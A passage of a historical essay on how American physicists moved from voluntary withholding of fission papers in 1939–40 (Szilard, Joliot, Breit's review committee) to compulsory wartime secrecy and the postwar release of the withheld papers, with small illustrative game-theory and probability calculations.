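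They also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. Nobody had tried such a pact before, and as far as they knew, the people behind it were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. In his telegram, Weisskopf mentioned only "various physicists" who had sent papers to the *Physical Review*, without naming Fermi. By then Fermi had agreed once to delay his paper, and Bohr had agreed to the whole scheme, but neither had contacted Joliot about secrecy.

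The French did not believe that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, even if every laboratory complied. Scientists there surely knew about chain reactions in any case.

Science Service had given the French physicists a further grievance. In February its writer Robert Potter had reported Roberts's work under a headline about explosive chain reactions, though he correctly noted that the delayed neutrons might be too few to sustain one. On 16 March the agency summarised the French note and wrongly called its result "a confirmation of" Roberts's announcement. The French had found the neutrons released in fission itself, while Roberts had found a side effect. Weart thinks they very likely saw this summary. If so, they read that Americans had beaten them to their own discovery, and soon afterwards other physicists in America asked them to stop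 publishing.

Joliot gave a narrower account at the time, in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that the request had embarrassed him, since he was "certainly one of the first" to understand the reasons for it. He had declined only because other laboratories were working on the question, and because scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what the energy from fission could lead to. He agreed with the principle of a pact, but thought that to be effective it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the subject.

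It is hard to know how far to trust this letter. Joliot wrote it within two weeks of the decision, whereas Kowarski gave his account in 1967. But Joliot was writing to the man he had turned down, and would have had little reason to mention money or rivalry. Both accounts mention doubts about who would take part, so we can be fairly confident that those doubts were one reason for the refusal.

Joliot's condition was also impossible to meet if he meant literally every laboratory. The laboratories likely to work on fission included the one in Berlin where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered it, and the purpose of the pact was to keep results away from Germany.

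His complaint that the proposal came "too late" was partly right. Newspapers were already discussing chain reactions, and physicists had known since March, largely from his own team's work, that fission released neutrons. But in the first week of April nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, and his team was about to send it to *Nature*.

### Trust and self-interest

Some of the French reasons were about trust and others were about what the French wanted, and a better agreement could have addressed only the reasons about trust. A small game between Columbia and Paris illustrates the difference. Each laboratory either holds its papers or publishes them. The payoffs are invented, and Columbia's is first in each pair.

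| | Paris holds | Paris publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Columbia publishes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both withhold the result, because they keep it from Germany and neither loses credit to the other. If only one publishes, Germany learns the result and the publisher gets all the credit, which leaves the laboratory that withheld with the worst outcome.

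Suppose Paris thinks Columbia will hold with probability *t*. If Paris holds, its expected payoff is 4*t*. If it publishes, its expected payoff is 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), which is 2 + *t*. Holding is better only when *t* is above two-thirds. So a laboratory can sincerely want the pact to succeed and still publish, because it is only 60 per cent sure that the other laboratory will hold.

A recorded date of receipt makes this easier, because the author can eventually prove that he was first. If that raises the payoff for holding alone from 0 to 1, holding is worth 1 + 3*t*, and *t* only needs to be above one-half. The held-paper scheme was therefore a sensible way to encourage physicists to hold their papers when they didn't fully trust each other to do the same.

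But suppose Paris thinks a bomb is very unlikely and wants to publish to raise money for nuclear power. Its payoff if both laboratories withhold their results might then be 2.5 instead of 4. Paris does better by publishing whatever Columbia does, since 3 is more than 2.5 and 2 is more than 1. If both sides face such a choice, but both would still prefer withholding together to both publishing, economists call the game a prisoner's dilemma. No assurance of Columbia's good faith would have changed Joliot's mind, though a promise of research money might have.

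Joliot's letter fits the version in which trust was lacking, but much of what Weart found fits the other version. If Joliot's main worry was trust, a letter from Fermi might have saved the pact. Weart writes that the effort came "within an inch of success", which is fair given how many people had agreed, but less convincing for the French, who had several independent reasons to refuse.

Szilard's plan after the first French note also looks odd in this game, because he wanted Columbia to keep withholding its results while Paris published, which is the worst outcome for Columbia. He was counting on Joliot to change course later, and he cared much more about preventing a German bomb than about credit. Fermi didn't expect Joliot to change course and saw only the loss.

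An agreement is harder to trust when more laboratories have to keep it. If each of five laboratories independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, that falls to 33 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all five keep it, each would have to be about 98 per cent reliable.

To join, a laboratory in this game needs a two-thirds chance that the other four will all keep the pact, or a one-half chance if there is a recorded date. If each of the four is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that they all keep it is 66 per cent, which is enough with a recorded date but just short without one. If each is 80 per cent reliable, the chance is 41 per cent, which is too low in either case.

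Real laboratories influence one another's decisions. Fermi wanted to publish because Joliot had, and Wigner warned Dirac that American scientists would cooperate but feared losing out if other countries published and they did not. When laboratories copy one another, they are more likely to all keep an agreement than the multiplication suggests, but one refusal can lead the rest to abandon it. According to Badash and colleagues, when Joliot's team went ahead and published, Szilard's group lost Fermi's cooperation and its agreements with Bohr, Tate, the British and the Carnegie physicists.

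The physicists may also have overestimated how many laboratories they had to worry about. Fermi and the French both believed that nuclear physicists everywhere were looking for the neutrons. Weart found that only Columbia and Paris were then doing this kind of experiment, which needed ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. He probably undercounted slightly, since Badash and colleagues quote a February letter in which Lawrence reported that Luis Alvarez was looking for neutrons at Berkeley too. Even so, a pact among two or three laboratories is much easier to keep than one among five or ten. If each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the pact, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent for two laboratories and 73 per cent for three.

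So an accurate list of who was doing the experiment might have helped Szilard more than another eminent supporter. He would have struggled to compile one, since Joliot had not answered his letter of 2 February, the closest Szilard came to asking him what he was working on. The list would also have soon been out of date, because each paper about neutrons gave other physicists a reason to start looking for them.

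### The French neutron count

On 7 April, which Weart gives as the date of the last cables, the French sent *Nature* their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Columbia's papers came out on 15 April and included Szilard and Zinn's rough estimate of two. The *Physical Review* could print a letter within about two weeks, so the meetings and cables had probably delayed the Columbia papers by a fortnight. *Nature* published the French estimate on 22 April, and within days physicists who had read it were alerting the British and German governments.

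Szilard took the defeat calmly. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he regretted the lack of a "universally accepted policy", but that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, physicists might still be able to stop certain kinds of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense". Smyth wrote that publication continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that authors withheld on their own initiative. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner cited nearly a hundred papers published since Hahn and Strassmann's discovery in his January 1940 review of the subject. Wellerstein puts the number of fission papers by the end of 1939 at more than a hundred.

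## Reviewing papers before publication: the American system of 1940

Physicists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission soon after the war began, but American journals went on printing fission papers. The "second line of defense" that Szilard had mentioned to Joliot began between February and May 1940, when Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded two other physicists to withhold one each. Pegram persuaded Fermi to do the same. By June, Gregory Breit was replacing this private persuasion with a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication.

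### Szilard's reactor paper

Szilard first hoped that the government would organise secrecy. In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, in response to a letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein. Five days after the committee first met, Szilard gave Briggs *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), which described how physicists might build a reactor from about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide.

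In the covering letter, Szilard added that it might be better not to publish some of this work. He thought that for a physicist who had not yet made a name for himself, this would be "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation, and he suggested a special fund to supplement the physicist's university salary. He said the idea came from his experience in March, when he and Fermi had agreed to delay their neutron papers.

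Extra pay would not have helped such a physicist get his next job, but Szilard had partly allowed for this. He wanted universities to release younger physicists from teaching for a year or two to work on uranium and then return to their existing posts. But the committee did very little that winter.

By February 1940 Szilard had heard nothing more from Washington, and he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on reactors made of uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated how a uniform mixture of the two would behave. Szilard instead spaced lumps of uranium through the graphite, so that neutrons would slow down mostly in the graphite, away from the uranium-238 that might absorb them. He concluded that such a reactor had a strong possibility of working. He asked the journal not to print the paper until he gave permission. Weart thinks publishing it would surely have encouraged reactor research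 in other countries.

Szilard was also using the paper as a threat. In *America 1938 through November 1940* he recalled telling Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action on uranium. Einstein passed this on through Alexander Sachs, an economist who could get letters to Roosevelt. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls this "political blackmail" and notes that Fermi and Szilard soon received their money.

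It is hard to know whether Szilard was bluffing. He had spent a year arguing for secrecy and would hardly have wanted German physicists to read his design. But he knew that other countries were experimenting with uranium while nobody in America was working on a chain reaction, and he may have thought that losing more time was worse than publishing. Either way, the threat worked, because it gave officials a reason to call another meeting.

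The committee met again in late April. By then, according to Smyth, it had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was set aside for uranium research. The committee asked Szilard to defer his paper. When he raised the wider problem of secrecy, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the physicists get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that the government would do nothing.

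Officials had asked one physicist to withhold one line of work and had told the others to make their own arrangements. This was not much help, but Szilard could now tell other authors, with some truth, that the government had an interest in the matter.

### A thesis, a measurement and a prediction

Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, had worked with Fermi on fission from the beginning. His doctoral thesis was about how uranium absorbs neutrons, which affects how many are left to continue a chain reaction. The thesis was already in proof in late April, when Szilard persuaded him to hold it back. Szilard had wanted a fund for physicists like Anderson.

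Meanwhile, the $6,000 the committee had promised in October finally reached Columbia, which spent some of it on graphite. Anderson and Fermi used the graphite to measure carbon's absorption cross-section, which measures how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron, and found that it was extremely small. By 15 May, Sachs could tell the White House that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought.

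Some invented figures show why this mattered. Suppose that each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, and that 55 of every 100 neutrons escape or are absorbed by the uranium without causing fission. If the graphite absorbs 4 more, the other 41 cause fissions, so *k* is 2.5 × 0.41, or about 1.03, and the chain reaction grows. If the graphite absorbs 8, only 37 are left, *k* is about 0.93, and the reaction dies out. A physicist who overestimated carbon's absorption by a factor of two could conclude that a graphite reactor was impossible.

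Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested that he not publish the number. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. At Szilard's next visit, Fermi told him that Pegram had come to see him and also thought the number should stay secret, and Fermi gave in. German physicists later got the measurement wrong and abandoned carbon, so this may have been the most valuable result anyone withheld.

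In April 1939 Pegram had decided in favor of publishing, and it isn't clear what changed his mind. The war is an obvious explanation, since Germany had invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940. But the carbon result was also more worth keeping secret, because nobody else was known to have a good value for carbon's absorption of neutrons, whereas in 1939 the French had also been counting the neutrons released by fission.

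The last of the four papers came to Szilard without his asking for it. On 27 May, Turner, the Princeton physicist who had reviewed the fission literature in January, sent him a draft letter to the *Physical Review* about getting atomic energy from uranium-238 (Turner, 1940, *Letter to Leo Szilard*). Turner wondered whether to withhold it. He suspected it was too speculative to do any harm, but he thought somebody else should judge.

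Turner's idea was that neutrons in a reactor would turn uranium-238 into something more useful. The steps are:

1. A uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and becomes uranium-239.
2. One of its neutrons changes into a proton, which makes it a nucleus of element 93, now called neptunium.
3. Another neutron changes into a proton, which makes element 94, now called plutonium.
4. Turner predicted that this last element would undergo fission.

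Physicists had thought of a natural-uranium reactor only as a source of power. If Turner was right, the same reactor would also turn uranium-238, which had seemed an obstacle, into material for a bomb. That material, plutonium, is a different element from uranium, so separating the two chemically is far easier than separating two isotopes of uranium. Weart writes that Turner had found the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it.

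This also made the papers that Szilard and Fermi had already withheld more dangerous than either man had realized. Szilard recalled that neither of them had thought of the possibility Turner raised.

Szilard wrote back at once. He said that his own paper was secret, implying, with some exaggeration, that there was an official effort to withhold papers, and he persuaded Turner to ask the journal for a delay. Turner had also complained, reasonably, that he couldn't make out the principle behind the secrecy when newspapers had just given so much publicity to separating isotopes. No one had yet written down a principle. An author who worried about a paper could ask Szilard, who would tell him to hold it.

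### The neptunium paper

This arrangement depended on authors worrying about where their work might lead. Turner had read nearly everything in print on fission, which probably helped him to see the implications of his idea. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, were studying a different question, whether elements heavier than uranium existed, and they found element 93 when they bombarded uranium with neutrons. The *Physical Review* published their letter on 15 June 1940.

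The Berkeley physicists had demonstrated the first and most essential part of the process that Turner had predicted. Weart's explanation is that they saw no connection between their work and fission. The journal was by then holding Turner's paper, but to reach his prediction, a physicist who read the Berkeley letter needed only to guess that element 93 would change into element 94 and that element 94 would undergo fission.

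Physicists interested in fission, some as far away as Britain, protested the publication. But it would be unfair to call McMillan and Abelson careless. Nobody had told them what to look out for, because that would have meant explaining Turner's idea, which was being kept secret.

Szilard ran into this difficulty when he wrote to Ernest Lawrence, the head of their laboratory, on 12 July 1940. He warned that if slow neutrons split the new substance of mass 239, Lawrence should keep this "a closely guarded secret" (Szilard, 1940). He called such a result one of the most important facts that could bear on the chain reaction. But he did not know whether anyone at Berkeley was looking into the question, so he left out the details and offered to send his reasons if Lawrence wanted them.

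Szilard still had to reveal to Lawrence which measurement mattered and roughly how large a result would be significant. Revealing this much to a trustworthy colleague was reasonable, but Szilard could not have sent the same warning to every laboratory that might do the experiment.

### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit had known Szilard and Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. He also had a standing among American scientists that Szilard lacked. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he had joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1939 and was already a member of the physical sciences division of its National Research Council, which coordinated scientific research across the United States. At a meeting there, he proposed that the council control the publication of fission research.

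Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, recorded Breit's account of this thirty-five years later. Breit remembered that some people at the meeting were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who afterwards told Breit he had been right. The meeting agreed to a committee on publications, and Breit became chairman of its subcommittee on fission. He described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

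Smyth and the Nuclear Museum date Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart and Quist put his action around the beginning of June. They may be describing different stages, since the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* says that Breit made his proposal in the spring and the council formally set up the committee in June.

On any of these datings, Breit had made his proposal before the neptunium paper appeared on 15 June, so the paper did not prompt it. The protests helped him by giving other physicists a fresh reason to accept his proposal. Judging by the *Physical Review*'s usual speed, McMillan and Abelson probably sent their letter at about the time Breit first wrote to editors.

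The parent body, called the Reference Committee, dealt with every field of possible military interest. It had nine members, with the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart in the chair. (Breit remembered the chairman as Frank Jewett, the president of the National Academy, but Smyth and the Academy's own history both name Eisenhart.) Breit's fission subcommittee had six:

- Breit himself;
- Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia;
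- Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee;
- George Pegram;
- Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Columbia, whom Szilard had separately asked to organise a committee of this kind;
- Eugene Wigner.

Weart describes the review as the work of physicists "with no government participation". This is true in that no official ordered or enforced it, but Briggs, who was reading the papers, was a government official.

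Authors submitted their papers to journals as usual. If an editor doubted that a paper was safe to print, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the members of the subcommittee for comment, then told the editor what they had decided. The subcommittee let some papers through as innocuous and withheld others. A withheld paper could still go privately to a limited number of people working on the subject.

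Breit also told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book. Each would carry its original date and an acknowledgment of the author's public spirit. This was close to the 1939 scheme for holding papers, except that Breit had arranged for someone to decide whether a paper was dangerous.

### What the review could miss

The subcommittee could judge only the papers that editors sent it. Smyth writes that editors sent papers when "the advisability of publication was in doubt", which left the first decision to them. The Academy's history describes a broader agreement, under which journals would submit all papers on uranium or other research bearing on national defence.

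The difference matters for a paper like McMillan and Abelson's. An editor who had to recognise the danger himself might have missed it, as the authors did. If he had to send in every paper that involved uranium, he would have sent theirs without needing to understand why it was dangerous. But the broader rule also requires reviewers to read many more harmless papers.

Sending a paper to several reviewers also makes it more likely that one of them will see a danger the author missed, though how much this helps depends on how many of them have to object. Suppose, using invented figures, that six reviewers work independently, and that each recognises a dangerous paper half the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one a tenth of the time.

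| Objections needed to withhold a paper | Dangerous papers withheld | Harmless papers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 47% |
| Two | 89% | 11% |
| Four, a majority | 34% | 0.1% |

A majority vote would be a poor way to find dangers that are hard to see, because most reviewers would often miss them. If one objection is enough to withhold a paper, the subcommittee catches nearly every dangerous paper but withholds almost half of the harmless ones. Given these numbers, requiring two objections is a fair compromise.

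Breit's reviewers could do better than any of these rules because they sent in comments as well as votes. If Wigner had seen what a paper implied, he could have explained it to the other five, and if he had objected by mistake, they could have talked him out of it. But discussion could not help with a paper that the editor never sent. If editors refer only 80 per cent of the dangerous papers, the 98 per cent in the first row falls to 79 per cent.

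The review did not cover newspapers either. In August Szilard wrote to Lawrence again because he feared that news about the fission of element 94 might leak to the press. He assumed that if Berkeley sent the result to the *Physical Review*, someone would officially ask Lawrence to delay publication.

### Whom Breit trusted

Breit stayed in close touch with Fermi, Urey and Wigner, none of whom had official clearance. He left Szilard out. He told Weart that there was some prejudice against Szilard, and that he also had a good deal of trouble over the theorist Hans Bethe, whom someone in a high position considered unreliable.

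Citizenship doesn't explain the decision about Szilard, since Fermi was not an American citizen either. But it did cause trouble for a technical subcommittee on uranium that Urey had persuaded Briggs to appoint, which included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner. In Szilard's account, Briggs opened its meeting by saying he would dissolve the subcommittee when the meeting ended. He explained that if the government spent heavily on uranium and the work failed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward if the advice had come from people who were not "American citizens of long standing".

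Leaving Szilard out deprived the subcommittee of the person who had done the most to think through both the graphite reactor and the secrecy problem, and who had seen at once why Turner's paper was important. He no longer had a say in the decisions, but he could still pass on a warning through Wigner, who was on the subcommittee and in almost constant contact with him. Szilard also appears among the correspondents in AIP's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*, a collection of letters between Breit, John Tate and others about the restrictions.

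### Why it worked in 1940

According to Weart, the review covered all American fission research within a few weeks. Researchers at Berkeley sent the *Physical Review* its first two papers on element 94 in January and March 1941 (APS News, 2024), and the journal did not print them until after the war. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee. Smyth congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation" and pointed out that the arrangement was voluntary.

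Breit was asking for much the same sacrifice that Szilard's group had asked for in 1939. The most obvious difference was the war. By late June 1940 the French army had collapsed, and Lawrence wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Lawrence had already known about fission, chain reactions and the war in Europe six months earlier, so the change was mainly in how the war was going.

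Lawrence had a further reason to agree, because the paper that had caused the protests came from his own laboratory. American physicists kept publishing for months after the invasion of Poland, and Anderson, Fermi and Turner all agreed to withhold their work before France surrendered, so the war alone does not explain the secrecy. The fall of France seems to have made it much easier for Breit to persuade nearly all the other authors to do the same.

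Breit's task was also easier because he needed agreement in only one country. The French, British and German physicists had stopped publishing, so an American who held back a paper was less likely to lose the credit to one of them. Some risk remained because physicists in the Soviet Union were still publishing.

Within the United States, Breit could rely on Tate, who still saw nearly all the important physics papers. When Breit asked him to hold back more papers, Tate had known about the problem since the spring of 1939, and his journal had already been holding Szilard's reactor paper since February.

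Breit's standing also helped his proposal, whereas the 1939 scheme had met resistance in Paris partly because of who was proposing it. Breit was born in Russia, but he was a professor at an American university and a member of the National Academy, and a committee of the National Research Council backed him. Some people still had reservations. The proposal was largely Szilard's, and editors would very likely not have accepted it as readily from him.

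If Breit had done nothing, someone else might well have set up a similar system that summer. Urey was also working on the problem, and Fermi and Wigner were making similar efforts. The *Physical Review* would have been the natural place to start, and the news from France would have helped them just as much.

How much the journals shrank afterwards is weak evidence of how much the committee held back. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. But physicists were also leaving their own research for war work, which Smyth writes reduced the number of papers reaching the committee "practically to the vanishing point".

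## Moving from voluntary to compulsory secrecy, and releasing the papers afterwards

Most of the physicists who stopped sending papers to Breit's committee were still doing research, but now wrote secret reports for the government, under rules they could not opt out of. Wellerstein told Grace that American secrecy changed gradually between 1939 and 1943. A period of "civilian secrecy", when civilians looked after the government's secrets, came between the scientists' self-censorship and the Army's secrecy. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* dates the main steps.

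| Date | Who took charge | What bound the people doing the research |
|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) | Oaths and secrecy pledges, then classification rules from August |
| June 1941 | Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) | A security clearance for anyone who saw classified information |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt's Top Policy Group, above the OSRD | The OSRD's existing rules |
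| June 1942 | The Army | Army security regulations and a strict need-to-know rule |

### From secrecy pledges to Army control

The NDRC was largely the work of Vannevar Bush, an engineer and the president of the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Its eight members included James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Admiral Bowen, who two months earlier had told the physicists to censor themselves. Bush wanted civilian scientists to learn which weapons the military needed and to tell officers what recent science could offer. The top commanders approved, but many officers below them doubted that professors could keep secrets.

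The committee's members took an oath of allegiance and required their staff to do the same, and the chief investigators on its projects signed secrecy pledges. In August 1940 the committee adopted the Army's and Navy's procedures for classified information and agreed to follow the stricter one wherever they conflicted. Scientists gave their reports a provisional classification, and the committee's secretary made the final decision. The committee also adopted compartmentalization, under which each person was to receive only the classified information he needed for his own task.

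Breit could only ask an author to wait, and the author kept control of the paper. A scientist who signed an NDRC pledge promised to keep quiet about results he did not have yet, and someone else would decide how secret they were. The two systems overlapped for a while. When the Berkeley physicists sent Tate their papers on element 94 in early 1941, the NDRC had existed for more than six months, but the *Physical Review* was still holding papers on a voluntary basis.

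In June 1941 Roosevelt created the OSRD, headed by Bush, and put the NDRC and its uranium committee under it. Bush kept the NDRC's rules but extended the clearance requirement from key staff to all employees who handled classified information. The uranium committee became the Section on Uranium and was later renamed Section S-1 because the word "uranium" revealed too much.

On 9 October 1941 Bush briefed Roosevelt, who decided to speed up the work and created the Top Policy Group to guide it. Its members included the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. As Quist reads it, Roosevelt had then essentially decided that the Army would manage the project once it became large. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Roosevelt sent Bush a short note on 11 March 1942 telling him to go ahead and requiring "absolute secrecy". Over the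 following years, officials took this to mean that they should hide even the project's existence. The Army took over on 17 June 1942.

General Leslie Groves, who soon commanded the project, enforced the need-to-know rule more strictly than the civilians had. A scientist who gave secret defence information to a newspaper could face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. Newspapers were much freer, as *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains. From 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked them not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing", but it had no legal power to make them comply, which put the press in roughly the position physicists had been in under Breit.

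### Why physicists accepted compulsion

Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once their countries were at war. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, eighteen months after the NDRC began asking for pledges. American physicists therefore moved into compulsory secrecy in peacetime, in stages, each only a little stricter than the one before.

Fermi answered "Nuts!" to Szilard's first request for secrecy. In a 1952 newspaper article, quoted in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the Early Britain's Way to Nuclear Energy* (Esposito, 2008), he recalled that he and a few colleagues had privately agreed to delay publication, and that "secrecy became compulsory" when the government became interested in the bomb. He called it an unwelcome necessity. He was looking back after a decade, but he did have less to object to when the government asked him for secrecy,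 because he had already given up publishing his best result, the carbon measurement.

Money was another reason to accept government secrecy. Szilard had detected neutrons in 1939 with a rented gram of radium, but a reactor needed tonnes of graphite, and the government was the most likely source of money on that scale. A physicist who kept the right to publish by refusing the government's conditions could not have done the reactor experiment.

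The number of physicists outside war work who might have protested was also shrinking, and Bush saw recruitment as a way to keep secrets. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overrode the refusal. He argued that the subject had already attracted a good deal of speculation in print, and that a scientist who might be a security risk was safer inside the project, under oath and observation. He thought that if practical results came near, the government should bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject and keep them under close control.

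Quist points out that scientist-administrators first imposed compartmentalisation, to win the military's trust, although many Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the military for it. The NDRC's secretary said afterwards that such rigid compartmentalisation had not been needed, but had probably made the armed services more willing to share secrets with an untested organisation. Groves testified in 1954 that the Army had not really dealt with security matters before the project. Szilard preferred dealing with the Army. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the Army feared only Congress, whereas the NDRC feared both Congress and the Army.

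### Whether the founders expected secrecy to last

Wellerstein writes in *Knowledge and the Bomb* that most of the scientists, administrators and officers involved believed secrecy would be strictly temporary. In his later book *Restricted Data*, he claims that the scientists also expected to control it themselves.

There is good evidence that the scientists expected secrecy to be temporary. Breit told editors in 1940 that he meant to publish the withheld papers, so he did not form that expectation in hindsight. In June 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in the Franck Report that the bomb could not remain America's secret weapon "for more than a few years". That September, Bush told President Truman that full scientific secrecy was impossible without changing much of American life. He thought the real secret of the bomb lay in its construction details and the manufacturing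 processes.

But Bush's own record is mixed. In 1944–45 he and Conant reportedly wrote a draft that became the basis of the May–Johnson bill, the first proposed law on atomic energy. The bill failed largely because project scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to its security provisions and the power it gave the military. It dealt with more than information, but its drafters clearly expected some secrecy to continue in peacetime.

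Whether the founders kept control depends on which founders Wellerstein means. Bush still had enough authority in February 1942 to overrule the Navy. The physicists who had started the withholding lost control in August 1940, when the NDRC's secretary got the final decision on their reports. Szilard spent the war under compartmentalization that he considered harmful. Reviewing Wellerstein's book in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), Jonathan Hunt writes that the scientists quickly lost the power to suppress such data.

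They had also expected secrecy to end when the reason for it did. In 1939 the reason was Germany, but by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, officials had found others. Wellerstein lists some of them in his reply to the reviewers, including surprising Japan and preventing Congress from shutting the project down. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to cut the project's budget and make his concerns public unless Stimson told him what it was for. Stimson refused, and Engel gave way. According to a count by Groves, reported in Shapin's *Loose Talk* (2021), only seven members of Congress officially knew about the bomb as the project neared success. Groves also wanted to keep as much as possible from all other nations, a reason that would outlast the war.

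### What secrecy cost

Some of the harm fell on people whom officials distrusted, such as the foreign-born members of the subcommittee that Briggs had dissolved in 1940. Officials also distrusted Compton, even though he was born in Ohio. Security agents followed Bohr, who was in the United States in 1944 under the name Nicholas Baker. Wellerstein describes this as mainly for Bohr's own good. Bohr and his son were so absent-minded that an agent had to save them from being hit by a car.

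Briggs caused the clearest delay. In 1941 a British government committee sent the United States a report concluding that the country could build an atomic bomb without great difficulty. Briggs did not pass it on. Eventually an emissary came from Britain to find out what had happened to the report, and he convinced Bush, who took control of fission research from Briggs's committee. Wellerstein told Grace that this was the real turning point in the American programme.

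Breit was also reluctant to share research on fast neutrons. Quist thinks that this and Briggs's handling of the report probably delayed the American bomb significantly. In early 1942 Breit took charge of fast-neutron research at the Chicago laboratory. He resigned in May, partly because he thought the laboratory was too lax about security, and Oppenheimer replaced him.

Szilard went much further, telling the Senate committee that compartments had kept American physicists from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for bombs. The British had no compartments and "were able to put two and two together". If the Americans had done the same, he thought, they would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe.

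The dates don't quite support him. The first bomb was ready in July 1945. If the delay lasted a full year, from October 1940 until Bush briefed Roosevelt in October 1941, then without it the bomb would have been ready in July 1944, a month after the Normandy landings. It is also unclear whether compartments caused the delay, since even in 1939, when physicists were publishing freely, hardly anyone had asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

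A better documented case is liquid thermal diffusion, a way of separating isotopes in a liquid between a hot surface and a cold one. The Naval Research Laboratory had begun developing it before 1942, and Groves knew by December 1942 that the laboratory had a pilot plant. The Manhattan Project took no interest until June 1944. Ross Gunn, a scientist at the laboratory, had asked the project for information, but his requests were supposed to go to Briggs, who apparently never answered them.

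According to Szilard, the project finally adopted the method because at least two scientists deliberately broke the rules and told Oppenheimer's staff about it. The staff then officially requested the information they already had. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. If so, starting eighteen months earlier might have saved more time, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

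Harold Urey gave the Senate committee a safety example. Workers at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant were going to handle solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start an accidental chain reaction if too much collects in one place. Urey said they learned of the danger only because a scientist from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, happened to visit. Quist doubts this, because a later informant told him that the staff already knew of the danger and had designed the equipment to allow for it. Measurements later also showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

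Groves thought compartments also kept scientists focused on their own work. He said that if he showed the leading scientists the whole project, "they would just be frittering from one thing to another". Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told him that technical progress depended on letting scientists talk across specialities. Groves accepted regular meetings where the heads of the research divisions shared their problems and results. Los Alamos completed the bomb under these looser rules, although Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, was a Soviet spy.

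Other scientists ignored the compartments. Szilard said that colleagues from other sites came to his office and told him things he was not supposed to know, because they "would rather violate rules than slow down our work". The formal rules therefore probably blocked less exchange than they were meant to. They also made a scientist's access to information depend partly on whom he knew.

### Releasing the held papers

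The government published a history of the project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and before the *Physical Review* printed any of its held papers. British members of the project had strongly objected to its release. Smyth explained the basic physics but was vague about the bomb's design and barely mentioned plutonium chemistry. The report was partly meant to show project scientists what they could safely discuss. Wellerstein observes that "disclosure could be a form of control as well" (quoted in Secrecy News, 2021).

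In November 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman worked out how to release the rest. Its first report was classified. Under the committee's plan, scientists would submit their wartime articles to a declassification office, which would send them to expert reviewers who had written guides to what was still secret.

The papers Tate held had never belonged to the project. On 5 March 1946 he wrote to Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, which published the journal, and Briggs's successor at the Bureau of Standards. He told Condon that he was sending the printer a group of papers that their authors had voluntarily withheld, and attached a list of 18 letters and articles. He expected some criticism and offered Condon the chance to stop him. Robert Garisto, a present-day editor at the society, found their correspondence in its archives and described it in *How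 the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024).

Condon took three weeks to reply. He agreed that further delay would only hold back research, but he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and suggested asking Tolman. Tate wrote to Tolman on 29 March. He said that the authors favoured publishing, and that he thought the letters contained nothing the Smyth Report had not already indicated. He added that it was probably too late to stop the letters.

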